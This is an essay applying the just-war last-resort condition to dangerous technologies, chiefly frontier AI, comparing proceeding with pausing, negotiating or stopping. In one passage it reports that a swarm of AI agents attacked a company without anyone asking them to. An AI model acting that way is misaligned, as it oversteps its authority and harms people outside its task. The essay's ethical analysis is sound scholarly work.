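# When is a risky technology a last resort? Proceeding compared with pausing or negotiating

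## What it means to call a risky project a last resort

People who develop a dangerous technology sometimes argue that they have to build it because every alternative is worse. This argument relies on the last-resort condition, an old rule from the ethics of war that allows a person or state to take a harmful or dangerous action only if no acceptable alternative is available. People have made versions of this argument about nuclear weapons, research on dangerous pathogens and the editing of human genomes. Advanced AI is the main current case.

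Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a clear example. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants those models to behave, says that AI could be one of the most "world-altering and potentially dangerous" technologies in human history, and that Anthropic is developing it anyway as a "calculated bet". The bet depends on Anthropic's expectation that powerful AI will arrive whether or not any one company builds it. Anthropic therefore wants safety-focused developers at the frontier instead of less cautious rivals, according to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026).

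*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be ...* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI could put humanity as a whole at risk if managed poorly. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, told the same meeting that people could lose control of the future to AI. Franzen (2026), who does not share the worry, reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the takeover risk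 is overblown. These are opinions, and nobody has measured the risk. But the last-resort question arises once a developer believes the danger is real and carries on, whichever estimate is right.

### Where the condition comes from

Last resort is a standard condition in just war theory, the tradition of thought about when a war is morally permissible. *Ethics of War Pt II* (Begby, Reichberg and Syse, 2012) gives the usual list of conditions for going to war: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, proportionality, reasonable hope of success and last resort. Three of the others matter most for technology. Just cause requires a serious enough wrong to prevent or correct, such as aggression or genocide. Proportionality requires that the harm a war risks not be excessive relative to the good it aims at. Reasonable hope of success rules out a war that is unlikely to achieve its cause,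 since the destruction would serve no purpose.

The last-resort condition also appears in public debate. Before the 2003 Iraq War, both sides accepted it but disagreed about whether the war satisfied it. The British politician Peter Bradley, who supported intervention, accepted that just wars must be a last resort and that diplomacy must come first, but said that diplomacy must have a limit (quoted in Fabre 2025, *Ours to question why*). Many opponents used the same condition to argue against the war, saying that UN inspections could eliminate any weapons of mass destruction just as well (Hurka 2008, *Proportionality and Necessity*).

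The rule can apply outside war because of its structure. Uniacke (2023) argues that last resort works like the necessity condition in self-defence, which requires that no less harmful means would achieve the same end. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objected that war differs a good deal from individual self-defence and that some wars aren't defensive at all. Uniacke grants both points and claims only that the two conditions share a structure. That is enough for the argument about technology, because it makes sense to ask whether a developer could achieve the same end by a safer course, even if the developer isn't at war.

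### The options, and what would count as success

Nobody can assess a claim that a project is a last resort without knowing what else the developer could do. For a dangerous technology, the developer has six options, including the project itself.

- Proceed, which means continuing to develop the technology now, with whatever safeguards exist. This succeeds if the technology arrives and the catastrophe doesn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds an aim for his own company: the overall risk from AI should come out lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.
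- Proceed more slowly, or with a narrower technology. Here success means that safety work catches up before the dangerous capabilities arrive, or that the narrower version (a system that only designs drugs, say) delivers most of the benefit and leaves the dangerous capability out.
- Pause alone. In a unilateral pause one developer or state halts while others remain free to continue. Its own share of the danger goes away, but the total falls only if rivals follow, or if the pause yields something that makes their work safer. If a more careless rival simply takes the lead, the pause has failed on its own terms.
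- Pause together. Several developers stop for a while, each on condition that the others do. The pause has to cover everyone close to the dangerous capability, they have to keep to it, and somebody has to use the time.
- Negotiate a binding agreement, with terms that outsiders can check and enforce. It has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, which is a harder test than a temporary pause faces. On the other hand it can succeed without stopping everything, if a limit on the most dangerous work is enough.
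- Give the project up. The developer loses the benefits, along with any influence over how its rivals behave. This succeeds if the world without the project is tolerable. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

A joint pause and a binding treaty are both negotiated agreements, in which several developers or states accept a halt or limit on condition that the others do too.

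The most detailed recent proposal supports the slower option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to take adequate time to align their models (roughly, to make them do what their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He said explicitly that this does not mean halting training. His follow-up in November added speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also gave a useful test for any delay, which is whether researchers could use the extra time to reduce the risk. Slowing down made little sense to him in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of the time. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic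 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also holds that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so a delay that gave researchers useful time could still fail this second test.

The alternatives to a project depend on its purpose. Hurka points out that the United States could have spent the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on development aid to Africa, perhaps with better results, but that just war theory doesn't count aid as an alternative because it wouldn't have achieved the war's own benefits. The same restriction applies to risky technologies, so a developer has to state its aim. In his essays, Amodei wants at least two things from AI development, which are to gain AI's medical and economic benefits and to keep authoritarian states from building it first. A narrow drug-design system could provide some of those benefits, but it wouldn't help keep authoritarian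 states from getting there first. If a developer switches aims whenever an alternative comes up, it can make every alternative look inadequate.

People also disagree about which options are open. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but only the first objection would rule a pause out. A pause that is merely undesirable still has to be compared with the other options. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, disputed the claim of infeasibility at the Security Council. He told members that the race between companies "is not a law of nature" and comes from choices the companies made, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The US government told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance, as Borenstein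 and Peltz reported. That lowers the odds of a binding agreement for now, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, since governments change their positions.

Leaving out the options between acting and giving in changes the question. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War*, if the only alternative to war is submission, last resort becomes the same topic as proportionality, which is about whether the benefit of fighting is great enough. The "calculated bet" likewise has only two options, building or ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Once the slower project, the joint pause and the treaty are also considered, it is not enough to show that building is better than ceding ground.

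### Three questions that get run together

People arguing about dangerous technologies often confuse three questions: whether the project is worth its risk, whether an alternative would serve better, and whether the developer has to try that alternative first. An answer to one can then be mistaken for an answer to all three.

Some invented figures show the difference between a project that is worth its risk and one that is a last resort. Suppose a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if a careless rival builds the technology first, and at 3% if the developer does. Leaving other benefits aside, building looks worth the risk because it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points. Suppose also that a joint pause would lower the chance to 1% if everybody kept to it. Building is still worth its risk compared with letting the rival win, but the pause would be better. The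 developer doesn't know whether the rival would agree to one, and we can't tell from these percentages whether it has to ask before building any further.

The answers to the first two questions can also differ in the other direction. If the developer's own project carried a 15% risk, building would be a bad idea even if it were the only way to beat the rival. Hurka makes the general point about war. A war can be proportionate without being a last resort, because milder means would achieve the same goods, or it can be the only way to achieve certain goods and still cause too much harm. Uniacke gives a practical reason for keeping such questions separate. She writes that conditions meant to guide action should not merge morally distinct elements of justification.

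Philosophers mostly agree that last resort concerns more than the first question, but they disagree about the other two. Shue, in *Last Resort and Proportionality*, takes the condition to mean that war is the least evil means of resistance, which answers the second question. On this comparative reading, which Hurka spells out, a dangerous action is a last resort only if its expected balance of good and harm is better than that of every relevant alternative. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, reports a different and very common belief, that people must first have tried the peaceful options with a reasonable chance of success, for a reasonable time, and those must have failed. Michael Walzer has objected to this try-first reading that, taken literally, nobody ever reaches the last thing to try. Aloyo himself takes the minority view that the condition should be dropped,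 because following it can mean causing or allowing severe harm. Uniacke, in *The Condition of Last Resort*, describes the condition as widely accepted, but adds that whether it is defensible depends on how best to interpret it and on its moral rationale.

Amodei's case against a pause shows why the sorting helps. He gives three reasons in the November essay: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. The second and third bear on whether the project is worth its risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. Someone could accept that complaint and still think a pause would go worse. The reason about authoritarian states bears on the second question. It counts most against pausing alone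 or only among democracies, and much less against a pause that authoritarian states had verifiably joined.

The three reasons leave open whether anyone has to attempt an agreement before going further. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while development continues, and he says the steps in his plan need not come strictly in order. That could be acceptable on the comparative reading, but it is the wrong order on the try-first reading, which requires attempting an agreement before continuing.

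According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Altman gave a related warning at the Security Council that the industry must not accept too much technological risk just because the benefits seem "too great and important to slow down". Large benefits help to answer the first question, but a slower project could still deliver the same benefits later, so the comparison has to include what would be lost through the delay.

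### Judging on the evidence available

"We had no alternative" can mean that no alternative existed, or that nobody could have known of one. The difference decides many cases. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, illustrates the difference with an example in which Attacker is about to kill Defender without justification. Defender can either shoot her dead or press a hidden button beneath his desk, which would raise an impenetrable barrier between them. He shoots her because he doesn't know the button exists, and nobody could expect him to know.

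The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but necessary given what a reasonable person in Defender's position could have known. Lazar uses the second, evidence-relative standard. He notes that in almost every real case of lethal self-defence there is some less lethal option that the defender doesn't know how to find, such as a shot at exactly the right place and angle to disable the attacker. If such unknown options counted, lethal defence would almost never be justified, which he calls "a very short route to pacifism". He argues that anyone who thinks defensive killing is sometimes justified, and not merely excusable, needs the evidence-relative standard, though he doesn't claim that the fact-relative one is mistaken. At this stage of his argument, defensive harm is necessary if a reasonable agent with Defender's evidence could not avert the threat while risking less harm, with harm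 to bystanders weighted more heavily than harm to the attacker.

The same reasoning applies to technology. There may be an offer that would persuade a rival government to negotiate tomorrow, or a safe design that no engineer has thought of. If the mere existence of such an option meant that a project wasn't a last resort, no project could ever be one.

But an act can fail this standard even if it turns out to be harmless. In another of Lazar's cases, Defender could shoot Attacker without endangering a bystander, but throws a grenade at her instead. By luck, her body blocks the blast and everyone survives. Throwing the grenade still fails the test because, on the evidence, it was very likely to cause unnecessary harm. By the same logic, a good outcome doesn't show that a developer was right to build a technology, and a pause that collapses may still have been the right thing to attempt.

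A last-resort claim that is reasonable one year can be unreasonable the next, by the same standard, because the evidence changes. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, and he said two things had convinced him: AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

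Lazar leaves open what reasonableness demands and when evidence counts as available. These questions matter a great deal for technology. Defender has only seconds to act and no reason to search under his desk, but a company or government has months or years, and can use some of that time to find out whether rivals would accept a pause and whether inspectors could verify one. It seems natural to count what a reasonable inquiry would find as available evidence, though Lazar doesn't go that far. If that's right, a developer that has never asked its rivals what terms they would accept is in a weak position to claim that no agreement is possible.

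## The view that alternatives must be tried first

A developer that has never asked its rivals for terms has an even weaker case under the try-first reading. If asking had a reasonable chance of leading to an agreement, the developer hasn't met the last-resort condition, even if it carefully forecast what its rivals would have said. Supporters of this reading disagree about how much effort it requires, and its plausibility depends heavily on the answer.

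### Strict and moderate forms

The strict form of the last-resort condition requires people to try every peaceful option before they use force. According to Christiansen, the US Catholic bishops said in 1993 that force is permissible only after all peaceful alternatives have been "seriously tried and exhausted." In *The Path to Last Resort*, Leaning (2016) also takes the condition to mean exhausting all measures short of war. A government that reasoned with an aggressor but never imposed sanctions would fail this test.

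*The Last of Last Resort* (Aloyo 2014) gives an example in which trying alternatives first is pointless. In a world of 26 states, A to Z, state A is committing crimes against humanity with weapons from state B, and the other states can impose sanctions only on one another. Those sanctions couldn't help anybody, but the strict form of the view still requires them before an intervention. In the published version, Aloyo similarly argues that sanctions alone were unlikely to end Syria's civil war in the short or medium term, and that waiting for them used up time in which other means might have saved lives.

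The moderate form requires people to try only the options that have a reasonable chance of success. Aloyo attributes this view to the philosophers A. J. Coates and Larry May. Coates asks for the "exhaustion of effective alternatives" and says that the duty to use sanctions depends on whether they would work. May asks for "the least violent and equally efficacious means, time permitting".

Aloyo treats these as the same position, but as worded they can require different things. Suppose a treaty has a 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a developer's own project has a 60% chance. If 40% is a reasonable chance, Coates's version requires the developer to try the treaty. On a literal reading of May, the developer can skip it, because the treaty is not equally efficacious. May's version, read this way, constrains developers much less than Coates's, since most are confident that nothing else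 would work as well as their own project.

The moderate form also requires giving each alternative enough time. Aloyo considers a government that rushes through diplomacy, targeted sanctions and full sanctions within a few hours. It wouldn't satisfy the rule, because most policies take longer than that to work. A company that proposed a joint pause and went back to work the next day wouldn't have tried that alternative either.

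### From a standing duty to a duty to try

Childress (1978), in *Just-War Theories*, gives the first part of an answer to why people should have to try the alternatives even if they can estimate how the attempt would go. He relies on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which always counts as a strong reason but can be outweighed by a stronger duty. For example, someone who breaks a promise because of an emergency may be doing the right thing, but they should still explain, apologise and try to make up for it later, because the promise still matters even when the emergency outweighs it.

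Childress thinks that anyone who wants to override the duty not to injure or kill carries a heavy burden of proof, and may not override it if there is another way to achieve the just aim. He lets people skip measures that they can't reasonably expect to succeed, so he is one of the moderates.

This gives people a duty to look for alternatives, since they can't know that there is no other way without looking. Whether they must also try the alternatives they find depends on how much proof they need. Childress leaves open whether a preponderance of the evidence is enough or they must be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. Lango (2014), in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, says that people who propose to use force must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would be just. American courts use that phrase for a standard between the two that Childress mentions. Lango adds that getting enough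 evidence sometimes takes intelligence work, so decision-makers can't always rely on what they already know.

For last resort, Aloyo quotes Lango as requiring this kind of evidence that each sufficiently detailed plan of nonmilitary action wouldn't achieve the goal, would be disproportionate, or would be substantially more awful than fighting. If the same standard applied to technology, a developer couldn't dismiss the general idea of a pause. It would have to take a particular proposal that specified who would stop what, for how long, and who would check, and show why that proposal would fail.

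Showing that negotiation would fail doesn't strictly require trying it. If a government has repeatedly broken similar agreements, its record might be convincing enough. But often there is no such record, and then the best evidence that rivals would refuse an offer is an actual refusal.

Childress gives some support for applying his argument outside war. He says similar criteria appear whenever people can't fulfil all their duties at once, and mentions civil disobedience and economic boycotts. He doesn't discuss dangerous technology. Extending the argument that far requires another premise, that exposing people to a serious risk breaches a duty to them even if no harm follows. Most people already believe something like this about drunk driving.

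### Reasons for trying that apply to technology

If that premise holds, there are several reasons to make a developer try the alternatives and not just estimate them. One is that a company that expects to earn a great deal from a technology, or a government that hopes to win a race with it, has an incentive to underrate the alternatives, and may do so sincerely. A rival's actual refusal is harder to distort than a forecast of one. This reason is an extension from the ethics of war, since Childress bases the burden of proof on the wrongness of killing and doesn't mention bias. It also has a limit. A developer that wants the talks to fail can make an offer that nobody would accept, which is why the bishops' word "seriously" matters.

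Trying an alternative also produces information, which is another argument extended from war. A rival's willingness to join a pause depends partly on whether it believes the others would keep to it, and this is difficult to judge from outside. An offer with definite terms gets a response, and even a refusal may reveal what the rival wants. This is a reason to try alternatives but not necessarily to try them first, because a developer can make its rivals an offer while it keeps building, much as Amodei proposes for the United States and China. A defender of the try-first reading could answer that building affects the response, since rivals may distrust an offer from a competitor that is still racing, and they give up more by stopping the closer they get to the goal.

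Irreversibility is a better reason for trying alternatives first. A developer can usually resume work if talks fail, but nobody can undo the spread of an escaped engineered virus. Walzer similarly calls war the last resort because of the unpredictable and unintended horrors it regularly brings. Aloyo replies that estimates of success and harm should already include this uncertainty, and that other policies have unexpected effects too. I think he is right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour trying alternatives first. Irreversibility does, but only if a failed alternative leaves the developer roughly where it started.

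The try-first reading also affects when people must start trying alternatives. Leaning argues that researchers now understand much better how wars and atrocities develop, which makes early action possible. By analogy, a developer that could see a race coming years ahead can't excuse itself by saying there is no time left to negotiate. The requirement can also become stricter. Christiansen quotes a passage from *When War Is Unjust* which argues that last resort must restrain people more if they turn out to have more nonviolent resources than they thought. Similarly, a new way of verifying a pause would restrain a developer more, because a pause that used to be hopeless might now have a reasonable chance.

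### Walzer's problem of lastness

Walzer's objection to the strict form is that nobody ever reaches the last thing to try, and that even people who had reached it couldn't know that they had. "There is always something else to do," he writes. A government could hold another round of talks, find a new mediator or give the sanctions six more months. Taken literally, the strict form would therefore rule out every war, which amounts to pacifism. It would likewise permanently ban a dangerous technology. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it directly instead of getting it from a rule that supposedly permits the project under some conditions.

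Walzer objects to the literal demand to try everything, but Aloyo also quotes him as saying that one always wants to see diplomacy tried before war.

The moderate form mostly avoids the problem, because it drops the hopeless options and limits the time for the rest. But new proposals can keep coming, since if a draft treaty fails, somebody can write a better one that may have a reasonable chance. A sensible version of the rule would count a revised proposal as a new option only if something relevant had changed, such as the government on the other side or the inspectors' ability to detect cheating.

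The threshold for a reasonable chance can also make the rule too weak. Suppose a developer sets it at 20% and has ten possible ways of approaching its rivals, each with a 5% chance of working. The rule lets the developer reject all ten, even though the chance that at least one would work is about 40% if the chances are independent. They probably aren't independent, since the same government may refuse every approach for the same reason. But the developer should still judge the approaches together before concluding that trying is hopeless.

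### When a failed attempt makes things worse

Aloyo has a more serious objection, because it also applies to the moderate form. In the working paper, Aloyo supposes that a reasonable chance of success is 51% and that sanctions meet this requirement. In this example, war is 95% likely to achieve the just cause and would impose the same risks on innocent people as the sanctions.

In the published article, the sanctions then fail. Meanwhile, the targeted state's leader has realised that war might be coming and has built up his forces, so a later war is certain to harm more innocent people than an early one would have. The chance of winning may even have fallen so low that war is no longer permissible. The moderate form still required the governments to try sanctions first, because the sanctions had a reasonable chance of working. Aloyo connects the example with Churchill's argument, which Coates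 cites, that the states opposed to Hitler might have avoided a great war by risking a little one earlier.

The example works because failed sanctions make the later war worse, not because of the gap between 51% and 95%. Governments that try sanctions can still fight afterwards, so they get two chances. If the later war still had a 95% chance of success, the two steps together would succeed about 98% of the time, slightly more often than fighting at once. But after the failed attempt the opponent arms, the later war does more harm and its odds may get worse. It also matters that Aloyo makes the sanctions as dangerous to innocent people as the early war. This removes the usual reason for trying a peaceful option first, which is that people expect it to do less harm.

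If a developer paused alone and its rival kept working, the developer would have to resume from behind, perhaps with less time for safety work than if it had never paused. Offering to pause together carries less of this risk, because the developer doesn't have to stop until the rival accepts.

Aloyo also challenges the assumption that peaceful options do less harm. In another example from the working paper, a war and a set of sanctions would achieve the same just cause with the same probability. The war would kill 50,000 people and the sanctions 100,000, and half the dead would be innocent in each case. Both forms of the try-first reading require the sanctions. Aloyo cites the UN sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which the researcher Joy Gordon estimated had killed between 200,000 and 500,000 people, although he notes that such high figures are disputed.

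Even negotiating first can lead to deaths. Aloyo asks readers to imagine that, shortly after the Rwandan genocide began, negotiations had a reasonable chance of ending it but would take two weeks. The moderate form would require negotiating first, even though armed intervention would have killed mostly fighters, and half as many people as died during those two weeks.

So a pause isn't necessarily the mild option because it involves no violence. A long one might delay a treatment that sick people need. But Aloyo can stipulate how many people die from waiting, whereas a developer usually has to guess and has a motive to guess high.

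### Deadlines and cheap failures

Defenders of the try-first reading can answer these examples by narrowing the rule. Aloyo quotes Lango's version, in which people don't have to attempt an alternative first if they can't reasonably expect it to be less harmful. This version wouldn't require anyone to try the deadly sanctions or the Rwandan talks first. Aloyo thinks that last resort then adds nothing to proportionality. But the two still differ if the developer has to attempt any alternative that it can reasonably expect to be less harmful, even when it would rather bet on its own project.

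A deadline keeps the search for alternatives from going on forever. It can also be part of that search, since Childress describes ultimatums as last measures of persuasion before force. A developer could publish its terms for a joint pause and set a date after which it would consider the offer refused. Childress also thinks a government going to war should explain its reasons to its own citizens, the enemy and third parties. If a developer did the same, outsiders could judge whether its offer had been serious.

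A deadline wouldn't have helped the governments in the sanctions example, though. The other leader would only have learned how long he had to arm. And a developer that wants the attempt to fail can set the date too early for anyone to accept.

The rule that alternatives must be tried first is more useful if it covers only those that would leave the situation little worse if they failed. Suppose a laboratory wants to alter a dangerous virus to find out which mutations help it spread. It could first run the experiment on a harmless relative of the virus. If that doesn't answer the question, the laboratory has lost a few months and some money, and it can still apply to do the dangerous experiment. Skipping this step would be hard to justify.

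AI developers, too, can try some alternatives without losing much if their rivals refuse. They can ask what terms the rivals would accept, or promise to stop if the rivals also stop. A unilateral pause of a year is riskier because rivals could use the year to get ahead.

The sanctions example doesn't refute this narrower rule, because failure there was harmful. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to judge how harmful failure would be, and a developer can always claim that even a month's delay would be ruinous. Lango's burden of proof helps here, because the developer would need clear and convincing evidence for that claim.

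Once narrowed, the rule no longer covers the hardest choices. A developer that follows it will try alternatives when little would be lost by trying them, before it takes a step that nobody can undo. But a long pause or an ambitious treaty might prevent a catastrophe if it worked and give the lead to a more careless rival if it failed. To decide whether to try one of those, the developer has to compare how each course is likely to turn out.

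## The view that last resort means better than every alternative

On the comparative reading, this comparison of likely outcomes is the whole test. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka answers Walzer's problem of lastness by saying that nobody should take the condition literally. In his view, governments should assess a war and its alternatives in the same way, by how much good each might do, how likely it is to succeed, and how much would be lost if it were tried and failed. To meet the condition, the war has to be better than every alternative on this assessment.

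On this reading, nobody has to try the alternatives first. A government with good reason to expect that talks would turn out worse than war can skip them, even if they have a fair chance of success.

### What goes into the balance

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka argues that a failed attempt at diplomacy can make the eventual war bloodier, and Aloyo argues the same about sanctions.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose fighting now would do 100 units of good and 40 of harm, for a balance of 60. Talks have a 40% chance of achieving the same good with no harm, and if they fail, the government fights anyway. If the delay changes nothing, the later war also has a balance of 60, and talks are worth 76 on average (40% of 100 plus 60% of 60). But if the delay raises the harm of the later war from 40 to 70, that war's balance falls to 30, talks are worth only 58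 on average, and fighting at once is better. The moderate try-first reading would require talks in both cases, if 40% is a reasonable chance.

The comparative reading can also be stricter than the moderate try-first reading. If talks had only a 10% chance of success and their failure did no harm, they would be worth 64, still more than fighting at once. A supporter of the moderate reading could ignore so small a chance, but someone who accepts Hurka's comparative reading could not.

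War came out ahead by only two units in the second case, which seems a poor reason to start one. But Hurka gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces, rather than simply adding them up. He also says that a war is disproportionate compared with diplomacy if it achieves some minor good only slightly better, because it adds a lot of harm for very little benefit. The same weighting would matter for a developer whose project carries a 4% risk of catastrophe and would replace a rival's project that carries 5%. A plain sum favours building, but Hurka's weighting might not, because the developer would be causing the 4% risk and only preventing the 5% risk.

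Any such calculation also needs a baseline, which is what would happen if the agent didn't act. Hurka imagines a war that kills 10,000 civilians but removes a dictator who would have killed 100,000. The relevant figure is the net saving of 90,000 lives. Developers reason the same way when they say that a more careless rival would otherwise build the technology. Hurka's method allows this reasoning if their prediction is sound.

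However, he doesn't let an agent count its own future wrongdoing as an alternative. A nation can't justify a hugely destructive war over a trivial cause by saying that it would otherwise start an even worse war with no just cause. Similarly, a company can't defend releasing a risky model by saying that it would otherwise have released a riskier one.

### Which benefits count

Hurka also limits which benefits can count in favour of a war. He thinks only the goods in its just causes, such as stopping an aggression, can help to justify the killing. A war might also end a recession, speed up research on nuclear power and please soldiers who are bored with training, but these benefits don't count, even though they are real. For the same reason, he doesn't treat development aid as an alternative to a war, however much good the money would do.

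Some goods can strengthen a case for war but cannot make one by themselves. Hurka takes this distinction from Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim, who call causes that are enough by themselves "sufficient" and the others "contributing". Deterring future aggressors is a contributing cause. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain had a just cause, but the islands were so remote and had so few inhabitants that this cause may not have outweighed the harm of a war. Hurka thinks deterrence may have done more than the original cause to make the war proportionate, though deterrence could not have justified the war without the invasion.

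He suggests a further test for economic goods, based on how they come about. If arms production ends a recession, the benefit comes from the means of fighting and doesn't count. If an aggressor has seized oil fields and driven up world prices, the benefit of lower prices comes from defeating the aggression, which is the war's aim, so it does count. Harms aren't restricted in this way, and nearly every kind counts against a war, including damage to the economy and the suffering of soldiers who don't want to fight.

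Applied to AI, the economic test would exclude construction jobs from building data centres, since these result from the means. It would include medical treatments that the finished system makes possible, if medical progress is the aim.

It is harder to say whether medical or economic progress could be a sufficient reason to risk a catastrophe. In *Last Resort and Proportionality*, Shue says that only resisting a great evil can be a just cause for war. A severe disease might count as a great evil, but faster economic growth probably wouldn't be a way of resisting one. But most people accept some road deaths for convenience and trade, so economic benefits can justify some risk to life outside war. A technology that could kill millions resembles war in scale, but nobody intends the deaths, as with road traffic. Hurka's rule for war therefore can't settle which economic benefits a developer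 may count. A developer that relies mainly on economic benefits needs a separate argument for why they can justify a risk of that size.

### Lazar's route to a definition

Hurka says that a war's extra benefits have to justify its extra harms. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar works out a similar trade-off for a single attacker and defender. He starts with a simple definition of necessary harm and revises it each time it gives the wrong answer.

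In ordinary English, a harm is necessary to avert a threat if the threat can't be averted without it. Because harm comes in degrees, law and philosophy usually count a defender's harm to an attacker as necessary if no lesser harm to the attacker would avert the threat. If a defender could save his life by breaking his attacker's leg, he may not kill her.

This version counts only harm to Attacker. Suppose Defender can stop her by shooting her in the arm or in the leg, with equal harm to her, but the leg shot might also hit a bystander. The leg shot is unnecessary, so the definition has to include harm to bystanders. But it shouldn't count all harm equally. If the leg shot hurt Attacker so much less that it did less total harm, even including the harm to the bystander, an equal count would require Defender to take it. Lazar thinks that is clearly wrong, because the bystander has nothing to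 do with the attack.

He therefore compares morally weighted harm, which is harm adjusted for how strong a claim each victim has not to suffer it. Harm to the bystander counts in full, while harm to Attacker counts for less, usually because she is liable, meaning she has lost the right not to be harmed in this way through her own conduct. The international rule on choosing between military targets of similar value goes further and counts only harm to civilians.

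Moral weighting makes it harder for developers to show that proceeding is a last resort. Defender can discount the harm he does to Attacker, but most of the people an escaped virus would kill have done nothing to make themselves liable, so the risk to them counts in full. Lazar thinks that harming people who aren't liable could be justified only as a lesser evil, when the harm inflicted is very slight and the harm averted is very serious.

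Developers have a stronger case than Defender in one respect. The bystander gains nothing from Defender's survival, but the people a developer puts at risk may be the same people it hopes to cure or to protect from a rival's project. This doesn't show that those people would accept the risk in return for the possible benefit.

Lazar next replaces actual harm with the risk of harm on the evidence available to a reasonable person, as in the cases of the hidden button and the grenade. But the definition still doesn't account for how likely each option is to work. Suppose Defender can disarm Attacker, which would break one of her ribs and has a 0.5 chance of saving him, or shoot her dead, which has a 0.9 chance. On the definition so far, he has to disarm her, because that could avert the threat and risks less harm. He would have to do so even if the chance were only 0.1. The definition therefore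 ignores the interests of the person under attack.

One solution is to require Defender to choose the least harmful option among those with a high enough chance of success. This needs a threshold for "high enough", which Lazar tries to set using proportionality. Defender may seek the best chance of survival he can get without doing disproportionate harm, and must then use the least harmful means that gives him at least that chance.

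This version gives the wrong answer when one option is only slightly better than another. If disarming Attacker had a 0.85 chance of success and shooting her had a 0.9 chance, Defender may kill her because no gentler option is equally good. The version also gives bystanders too little protection. If Attacker would use a bystander as a human shield against a bullet, Defender may still shoot whenever shooting is even slightly more likely to work and the harm is proportionate. Changing "equal or better" to "similar or better" doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs in cases just beyond the boundary of similarity. The same objection applies to a literal reading of Larry May's "equally efficacious".

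Lazar's final definition has no threshold. Under it, a defensive harm is necessary if a reasonable person with Defender's evidence could judge that, compared with each less harmful option, the extra protection for the victims justifies the extra risk of morally weighted harm. In the original case, Defender has to decide whether an additional 0.4 chance of survival justifies killing Attacker instead of breaking her rib.

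In Lazar's example, one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second inflicts five more units to avert only four more, so one unit is unnecessary and the option fails the test. In real cases nobody has such units, and Lazar offers no formula for the trade-off. People can agree on his definition and on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether the extra protection is worth the extra harm.

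The stakes affect the answer too. If Defender is protecting nine other people as well as himself, any increase in the chance of success is worth more. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, a difference of one percentage point in its probability amounts to 10 million expected deaths. A developer can use this to argue for a project that is slightly more likely than a treaty to prevent the catastrophe, and a critic can use it to argue against the project if it is slightly more likely to cause one.

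### How Lazar's test differs from Hurka's

On Hurka's reading, only the best option passes the last-resort test, but on Lazar's more than one can pass. Suppose Defender can do nothing, break Attacker's arm, behead her with a sword or shoot her. Shooting her is the most likely to work, and the other two attacks are equally likely to work. Beheading her fails the test because it does far more harm than breaking her arm, with no better chance of success. Breaking her arm passes because the only less harmful option is to do nothing and be killed. Shooting her also passes if the better chance of success justifies the extra harm. In that case Defender may shoot her, or he may break her arm if he is reluctant to kill.

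Similarly, a slow and careful project could pass Lazar's test even if a faster, riskier one had a better expected balance. The test requires an option to be better only than its less harmful alternatives, so the more dangerous of two options has to be justified against the safer one.

Lazar also thinks that doubts about the threat make necessity harder to satisfy. The less confident Defender can be that the threat is real and unjustified, the more weight he has to give to the harm he does and the less to the harm he averts. In an extreme case he would have to surrender or rely on nonviolent means unlikely to work. A developer that says it must beat a careless rival is often unsure how much progress the rival has made and how careless it is. Those doubts should make the developer more willing to accept a safer alternative with a somewhat lower chance of success.

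Lazar prefers a more permissive standard for war than for individual self-defence. Soldiers are usually much less certain than individual defenders about whether the threat they face is real and unjustified, so he thinks the self-defence standard would make wars implausibly hard to justify, even wars that most people think are right. A developer also has to act under great uncertainty, but to claim the same leniency it would have to show that some projects carrying a risk of catastrophe are clearly right in the same way.

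### Necessary for what?

Both tests work only if people know what the dangerous action is for. Uniacke says a claim of necessity is incomplete until somebody answers "necessary to/for what?" For a technology, the answer largely determines which alternatives exist.

Suppose a company is building a general AI system. If its aim is to cure a particular disease, the alternatives include a narrow drug-design system and ordinary medical research. If its aim is to stop a careless rival, the alternatives include an agreement with that rival. If its aim is just to have a general AI system, there are no alternatives, because every other course leaves the company without one.

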